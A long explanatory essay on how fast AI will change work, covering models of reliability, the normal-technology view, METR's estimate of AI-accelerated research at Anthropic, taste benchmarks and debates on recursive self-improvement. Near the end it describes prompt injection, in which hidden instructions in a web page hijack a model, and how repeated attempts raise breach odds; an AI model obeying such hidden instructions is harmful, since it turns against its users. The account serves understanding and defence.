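The full model places the pylons at random, with an average of λ pylons per unit of distance. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, which is twice as long. Gans sets the value of not using AI at 0, and the value of using it at:

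value = 1 − (expected squared error ÷ q)

Here q is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to check for, and low when they are costly. The expected squared error, averaged over a gap of length X, is X/6. Someone who can't see the gaps should therefore use AI only if:

q ≥ (2/λ) ÷ 6 = 1/(3λ)

This is the model's main result on adoption. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would put the threshold at 1/(6λ), and would make AI look worth using for some people who would be worse off using it.

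In the bridge example, a limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1, so the same formula can give the value of crossing. The table also shows what happens when developers double the number of pylons.

| Bridge | Average span | Average span experienced | Value of crossing everywhere | Value of crossing only spans under 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans of 2 m and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Spans of 1 m and 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 0.43 | 0.43 |

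In the original bridge example, a user who can tell the spans apart benefits from AI, but one who can't would lose by relying on it. A system that accurately signalled its own uncertainty could therefore be worth adopting long before it was good enough to trust everywhere. Without such signals, users can learn where AI works only by trying it, so those who avoid it don't learn. Gans finds that this learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

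Doubling the number of pylons leaves the bridge as uneven as before, since long spans still make up 80% of it, but a user who can't see the spans now gains instead of losing. The model therefore explains why adoption can lag behind average performance, but it doesn't imply that adoption will be gradual once it starts. Users with the same tolerance for mistakes would all switch at the same moment, so adoption is spread out only if users differ in that tolerance, as a hospital and an advertising agency presumably do. A group of similar companies might switch within a short time.

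Gans's model is theoretical, but Narayanan's team has tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could safely use the first kind of agent on the tasks it always gets right, but would have much less use for the second. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between the two.

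The team also looked at whether agents can handle small changes in their environment, whether they can detect if they have succeeded, and whether their failures are recoverable. According to AI as Normal Technology, models released by three leading companies over about two years became much more accurate, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, and work without a person all at once, though any two of these are possible together.

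This is good evidence that unreliability has held back adoption, but not that it will keep doing so. In the visual test by Kelly and colleagues, the best model's score fell by only about five percentage points when it had to be right every time. The tasks in that test are much simpler than those Narayanan's agents do, but the result suggests that models can become highly accurate and highly consistent at the same time.

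### No milestone that puts everyone out of work

Narayanan gave the keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul to researchers worried about their own jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their conclusions would hold even if AI recursively improved itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. In the keynote, Narayanan makes an exception for such AI but keeps most of that reasoning.

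Narayanan said that no milestone in an AI company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. People would still have to integrate a better model into a hospital's computer systems, write down what experienced lawyers know, and change the regulations that forbid its use. Even a perfect drug candidate might need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients. By the same argument, he thinks existing models are already capable enough to transform the economy, and that gradual adoption will do so over a couple of decades even if the models never improve.

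He also doubts that much improvement on human performance is possible at many tasks. Nobody, however intelligent, will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because small errors in a chaotic system grow too fast. The 2025 essay similarly predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If most important tasks are like this, Toner's long-run claim is also doubtful, because AI could match the best people without surpassing them.

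The limit doesn't hold in chess and mathematics, where AI has found moves and proofs that people had missed for a very long time. Second Thoughts adds that AI wouldn't need better judgement than the best people to have a large effect. Millions of copies of an excellent engineer, working at computer speed and sharing what they know, might be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that intelligence and power are different. Modern people have nearly the same genes as their ancestors but control their environment far better, because they have inherited more knowledge and better tools. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan says he hopes that people using AI will stay ahead of AI working alone, but that keeping it that way will take political effort.

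Narayanan still expects jobs to change radically, and compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who do almost none of the lifting but remain in control. As AI takes over tasks whose results are easy to check, people will spend more time deciding what to do and judging whether AI has done it well. Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. For example, AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, which creates work for lawyers. Radiologists and translators have not disappeared, despite predictions that they would.

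By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will, and they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. They want to ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing if clinical trials are holding back new medicines, and whether regulators could work differently.

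This makes the forecast of decades less fixed than the comparison with electricity suggests. If reformers removed the bottlenecks, change would speed up even with no improvement in AI. Newman makes a similar point about the original essay, which he thinks depends on a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep AI under close supervision even when removing the supervision would be profitable. Even if the prediction is right, people might not make that choice, because competition could push companies to let AI work unsupervised before it is reliable.

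### The stronger claim that AI will prove unimportant

The gradual-change view attracts some readers who want a more dismissive conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Their argument is about what happens between a capability and its effects, so the quality of any one model does little to support or refute it.

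Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, comes closer to the dismissive view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), from a talk he gave to historians that November. He says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" and calls the process boring. His claim is about how people adopt AI, so it could be true even if AI eventually changed almost everything. Most households presumably adopted electric light in an ordinary way too.

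Anyone who concludes from AI's ordinary adoption that the technology is unimportant would also have to show that its strengths are in work of little value, or that organisations will never reorganise to use them. Counting ordinary users can't show either, because some effects need very few users. Alpöge and Claude changed mathematics without waiting for other mathematicians to adopt anything, and a single group of attackers could breach a bank's security.

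Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, accepts much of the evidence for the dismissive view but not its conclusion (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). After a few weeks away from work, he found that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. He calls it "still a rounding error in everyday life", because most people have not gained any new physical goods. But he thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century. A minor technology and a major one in its early years would both have small effects in 2026, so seeing small effects now does little to distinguish them. Small effects after another decade of rapidly improving AI would be much better evidence that AI doesn't matter.

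### When slow institutions meet fast AI

Slow institutions will not necessarily have time to adjust to AI. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, accepts that they are slow but worries about the gap this creates between what AI models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them, which he calls the "capability overhang". He wrote in September that many concerns about AI come down to how slowly human systems keep up with its development.

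Mollick's own examples are playful. He had GPT-6 Astra turn Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D action game. He had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, and it placed about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots, labelling each one as certain, a guess or unknown. He estimates that projects like these would have taken people weeks. He still saw plenty of flaws, and he had to choose the projects and know enough to ask for corrections. Even so, he thinks current models are good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and Narayanan agrees.

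Narayanan sees the delay as a chance for people to shape how AI spreads, while Mollick's later reporting in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) suggests that the delay can itself be disruptive. Executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. These teams were finishing projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months, and intruding on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments. This led to strain, infighting and urgent questions about how to coordinate anyone's work, rather than a company-wide boom.

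Mollick blames this partly on the design of AI products, which let one person work with one AI or direct many agents. If a company gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI each, they all work in private accounts and the company gains no advantage as an organisation.

These are stories from executives, and nobody has measured the tenfold or hundredfold gains. The companies had also adopted AI aggressively, so they are probably unlike most employers. Narayanan could reply that conflict over who does what is part of the adaptation stage, and that factories must have gone through it too. But the stories show how a company could face pressure to reorganise while its average productivity hardly changed, and this kind of disruption would not appear in economy-wide figures for some time.

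An overhang also makes the eventual pace of change harder to predict. If AI improves faster than organisations learn to use it, unused capabilities accumulate, and removing one obstacle could release several years' worth of change at once. This is more likely in office work than in medicine. A company that solved the coordination problem could apply the solution across many departments, and its competitors could copy it, whereas each new drug would still need its own trials.

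## The case that AI research will soon remove the weaknesses

Narayanan's case for gradual change has an exception for AI that recursively improves itself. People who hold the temporary-weakness view think such AI is only a few years away. Most of them agree that current models are bad at many things, but they expect automated AI research to produce models without today's weaknesses. If they are right, an employer who plans around what AI can't do in 2026 is relying on limits that will not last long.

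### Straight lines on a graph

Aschenbrenner made the best-known early version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chart that Toner criticises comes from these essays. Its vertical axis is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and efficiency were each growing about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. Growth of this kind had taken OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years. He extended the line for another four years and projected an automated AI researcher by about 2027.

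He also expected this system to be a drop-in remote worker that could work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner thought many companies would still be working out how to use weaker models when it arrived, so the economic effects could come suddenly. He thought data centres full of automated researchers would then improve their own methods until they could solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else, as Reed (2026) summarises in *The Goodhart Singularity*.

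Nobody can score the forecast yet because its date has not passed. AI companies now use AI for a large part of their research, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but no AI system can do everything a remote employee does. We also can't tell from a graph of effective compute which abilities the next tenfold increase will bring. Some models still miscount coffee mugs, for example, even though models have gained a great deal of effective compute since GPT-4.

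### How Patel changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect a longer wait. His June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* described continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after training has finished, as a huge bottleneck. A new employee may not be much use in the first month, but can be hard to replace after half a year of corrections and small discoveries. Language models don't build up experience like this, and Patel argued that this made them less productive than their other abilities would suggest.

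On 13 November 2026 he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. By 2030 he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

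Patel still doesn't think models can learn on the job, but he has changed his mind about whether this weakness will stop AI from automating AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a follow-up from 24 November, he says models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

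Patel starts his argument with mathematics, where models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks they improved so quickly because mathematics is easy to check. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful new questions, and Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

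Much of AI research is also easy to check. Mathematicians want to understand ideas, and may value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies care more about results. They want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by training a model and measuring it. An AI system that could try thousands of changes and borrow ideas from neighbouring fields would do what AI companies most need.

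Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central technique, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. The invention looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a researcher in 2015 would also have seen many techniques that led nowhere. But AI can try large numbers of combinations of techniques better than people can, provided there are enough computers to test them.

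Patel also expects automated research to make about six years' worth of progress in a single year, as much as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Finally, he expects the resulting methods to work in every field. Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers first built them for school mathematics and simple programming, then found many other uses for them. By the same logic, a method that let models learn quickly from experience would help them in a hospital as well as in a laboratory. The weakness that worried Patel in 2025 would then be another research problem for the automated researchers to solve, and the future Pueyo drew, with AI better than people at everything, could arrive within a few years.

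Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. The second half depends on how much faster research becomes and whether the gains spread beyond the kinds of work that AI companies can test.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

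The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It then compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
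| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about as much improvement as 23 months did before. METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made its later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

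*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% figure would mean that AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and that other changes accounted for the rest of the increase. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

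Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the case also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

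Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a report the company published in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

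A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

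### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow AI development that would otherwise be invisible. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its work logs, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each kind was.

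By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The increase is too large for moderate grading errors to account for it. But Claude graded its own contribution, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but the slowest ones still depend on a person, the research as a whole may advance only slightly faster.

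Other measures of activity have also risen faster than progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, if a line of code is still worth what it was before AI wrote most of the code. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the calculation. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows how much they wanted the agents' help, but it is weak evidence of what they achieved with it.

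Doubling the pace is a large effect, but Patel's argument requires roughly six times the old pace. His supporters can answer that the pace is still rising. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last tasks could be much harder to automate than the first quarter of them, in which case the trend would flatten before it reached near-full automation.

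### Choosing the right experiment

People could remain essential to AI research even if AI wrote all the code, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this judgement "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it with eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing training data and protecting a model against malicious prompts.

The model Jaffe and Sherburn were testing proposed an experiment in words, read the results and proposed another. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so a model could not do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip that AI developers commonly use. They also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task with the same coding agent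 and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt became the baseline for that task.

The main measure is how much less computing time a model needs to match the expert:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Better taste in this sense has the same effect as faster chips, which helps a company that is always short of chips.

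Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Before December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled every three months. If that pace continued for a year, the multiplier would rise sixteenfold.

The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Models are reaching the expert's result much sooner, but they are not pulling further ahead of it at an increasing rate. Patel's argument needs automated researchers to do more than repeat human results, so the slower trend may be the better guide to whether he is right.

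Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the research literature in the models' 540 final submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had none either. Most of the experts and most of the better models combined existing methods, which may be all that anyone can do with one chip and 40 hours. Combining existing methods might also be enough for a lot of progress, if Douglas is right about the transformer.

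A more serious problem for Patel is that every task came with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model did not know how they would score it and had to build its own test. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall is statistically significant, because there were only four tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the human experts had the score to guide them. But we would expect falls like these if AI's research ability depends on having a clear goal.

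Models also did too little to rule out luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, while the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, where AI looks weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A brilliant idea that no person had thought of would score poorly,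 so the test measures resemblance to human researchers more than quality.

Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they find that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Nathan Lambert expects the same split in AI research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature", because good ideas will be scarce.

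### From AI research to everything else

Patel's last step is the one that would remove the weaknesses, and it has the least evidence behind it. Reed had already criticised it in May 2026. He accepts that AI may come to automate AI research completely, but he doubts that a data centre full of brilliant automated researchers, mostly cut off from the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

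Reed thinks models become good at whatever they practise, and that their uneven abilities mainly reflect their training data. AI companies often improve a model by building environments for it to practise in. Reed cites an account from Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, in which an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure. If new skills have to be added one at a time like this, automating AI research would not suddenly make a model good at everything.

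Reed argues that better learning methods that need fewer examples won't solve the problem, because for most jobs there are no examples to learn from. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code on the internet, but for most other work the internet has only descriptions, commentary and advice. He compares learning a job from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed is also sceptical of simulated practice. Automated researchers would have to know whether their simulation was accurate, which is hard even in programming. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. In other work, the necessary information doesn't exist until customers, voters or enemies respond to what someone has done. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops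 being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI could keep improving its scores on its own tests without getting much better at anything outside them.

Reed still expects the world to look nothing like today's within 50 years. He thinks superintelligence will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy and learning from the results, which takes time. He lists Patel among the people who had argued for a version of this view. If Reed is right, the slow adoption that Narayanan describes would limit AI's capabilities as well as its effects.

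Cindy Wu put a related objection to Patel on the social network X. She wrote that climbing a metric "involves defining it", and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas into goals that a model can pursue without cheating. The TasteVal results with hidden scores partly support her. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the best current models' final submissions when a score was available, although they had designed the tasks to make cheating difficult.

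Patel replied on 24 November that AI researchers already have good metrics. One is how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, and this metric has guided most of the progress in the first stage of training. He also suggested metrics that don't depend on any particular kind of AI, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

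He also answered the point about data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But most improvements to the data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers did this work without being experts in the text's subjects, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

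This is a good answer to the claim that only people can improve training data, but it doesn't really answer Reed. Filtering the internet better won't produce a record of how a hospital manager handled a difficult year if nobody wrote one down. The video game test is a better answer to Reed. Thousands of games exist, each has its own rules, and a computer can keep score, so researchers might be able to use them to develop a model that learns quickly in unfamiliar situations. Such a model would still have to spend time in a hospital before it could run one well, but it might need weeks rather than the years Reed expects, and then share what it had learned with every other copy.

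Past progress fits parts of both arguments. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, including many things that nobody specifically trained it to do, as Patel would expect. But gains can stay close to what developers train for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on a test called WeirdML V2, in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their training on such conditions. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 is mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it can't show that AI is improving twice as fast at work without clear answers.

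### How far AI could go on the same chips

Automated researchers would also need computers for their experiments. New chips and power stations take years to build, so an explosion of progress within a year or two would have to come mostly from better software. People call this possibility a software-only singularity. Better AI would use existing chips more efficiently to design even better AI, and this cycle would continue long enough to make an enormous difference.

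That depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find as AI gets better at looking for them. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months the first time. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about three years and make the software roughly a thousand times more efficient. If each takes 10% longer instead, the same ten doublings take about 16 years. The two cases are much closer at first, with the second doubling taking about eight months in one and 13 in the other.

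TasteVal gives some reason to think that skill can make up for a shortage of chips, because a researcher with better taste needs fewer hours of experiments. Thinking for longer may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, though the uncertainty range included no improvement. They also put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as fast in the enormous experiments of leading AI companies as it does on a single chip.

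### Kokotajlo and Erdil

This question about software is the main point of disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed it on 27 November 2026 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% | About 20% |
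| Date for automation | AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Full automation: median of 2040 |
| Expected in 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

The dates in the second row make the two men's disagreement look larger than it is, because one date is for automating AI research and the other is for full automation, a much larger achievement. Erdil could be right about 2040 even if AI took over most AI research in the next few years.

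Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in a software-only singularity. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, assuming fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up, probably by a lot, once AI research is fully automated. He thinks AI's limitations, such as needing far more data than a person does, would then "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that can learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. Reed disputes this step.

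METR's findings support Kokotajlo's view to some extent, since many people had expected less acceleration by now. But they are weak evidence for a software-only singularity, because Anthropic was still adding computing power while its progress sped up, and nobody has seen what happens when the chips stay the same and only the software improves.

Waiting until 2029 might not settle the argument. Suppose someone trusts both men equally today and treats Kokotajlo's probability as exactly 50%. If 2029 begins without AI better than every human expert, that person should become about 62% confident in Erdil's view (0.8 ÷ 1.3). If such AI does arrive, they should become about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Both men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one is high enough that the world needs a sensible plan.

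## Which weaknesses persist, why, and whether the gaps are closing

Kokotajlo thinks AI's limitations would disappear once AI systems did all the research, while Reed thinks many would last until AI had practised the work itself. Who is right depends partly on what causes the limitations. Toner suggested four causes in her 2025 talk: results that are hard to check, context that is hard to put into text, adversaries, and physical work. Patel's essays describe a fifth, that models don't retain what they learn on the job. Toner did not claim that any of her four would limit AI permanently. Recent progress has affected some of the five much more than others.

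### Results that are hard to check

Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works only if something can score the attempts easily and reliably. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, but a company may not know for years whether its strategy was good. Toner gives the everyday example of arranging a summer of camps for two or three children, where the camps vary in length and quality and the children have friends going to some of them. The resulting plan is hard to score, even though the task isn't intellectually demanding.

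Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose forecast was lower than METR's findings, has tried to estimate how much difference easy checking makes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how he gave AI two software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and a program he had built coordinated the AI's work. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project it matched or nearly matched a large closed-source program in some respects, but its version had bugs, missing features and poor code.

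Greenblatt expresses results like these as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully half the time. As of 1 March 2026, he put the horizon at between a month and several years for software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That was about 20 times longer than on METR's standard set of tasks, whereas he had expected it to be only about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's set. The horizon was therefore roughly 40 to 60 times shorter for ordinary work at an AI company than for the software tasks best suited to AI.

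These are estimates by one researcher, Greenblatt, who thinks the gap could be well over 100 times. They also describe tasks that AI fails half the time. At 90% reliability, he expected the horizon on easily checked software to be only hours or days, even at the end of 2026.

When work is easy to check, developers get a training signal and the AI can correct itself as it goes. It can write tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. An AI that always noticed and repaired its mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely, which is why Greenblatt thinks each doubling of the horizon eventually becomes easier than the last. On work that is harder to check, AI often makes silly mistakes and doesn't recognise them.

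Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when AI can no longer easily check its own work, even if developers could still check such work during training. The further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller. If he is right, the missing training signal that Toner emphasised matters less than the lack of a test the AI can run itself. An employer might then be able to reduce the weakness by building better tests, without waiting for a new model.

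However, easy checking doesn't make up for a lack of ideas. Greenblatt also gave AI a research task with a clear score, improving something that people had already optimised well. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by tweaking, because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

Later models have gone further on large software projects. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic engineer giving Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asking for a prototype operating system. Fable organised more than 1,000 AI agents, which worked day and night for eight days. The system they produced starts on a real laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen. Anyone can see whether an operating system starts, so this result extends the strength Greenblatt described, but it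 is little evidence about the summer camps.

### Context that nobody has put into text

A model can use only the information it receives. A programmer can give it an entire codebase, which is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward university websites, follow guidance that is scattered across documents and sometimes out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. She also has to stay on good terms with those people so they will help.

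Someone could perhaps build an AI system that handled all of this for Georgetown, but Toner expects it would be a one-off, because another university would have different websites and people. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work first on other problems, such as programming, where an improvement helps millions of customers at once.

Models have become much better at operating software. In 2025 Gemini could not reliably click a button in an online shop. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the model scored 51.4%, compared with 31.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better, at 53.9%.

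Awkward websites are therefore a smaller obstacle than they were when Toner spoke. But better software skills don't help an AI know that a document is out of date, or that a particular administrator prefers a phone call, unless somebody has recorded that information where the AI can find it.

### Adversaries who look for the weak spot

Banks, online shops and armies have to deal with people who want their AI to fail, whereas scientists who use AI in their own laboratory have no reason to sabotage it. Toner's main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

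Adversaries make uneven abilities more dangerous because they choose which tasks the AI faces. The small model trained on the 15 puzzle, for example, could not finish a board that was one move from the solution. Such a board would almost never come up by chance, but an opponent who knew about the flaw would use one every time.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attempts to hijack it and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

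chance of a breach = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. A failure rate that would be excellent in a research assistant could therefore be unacceptable in an agent that handles payments.

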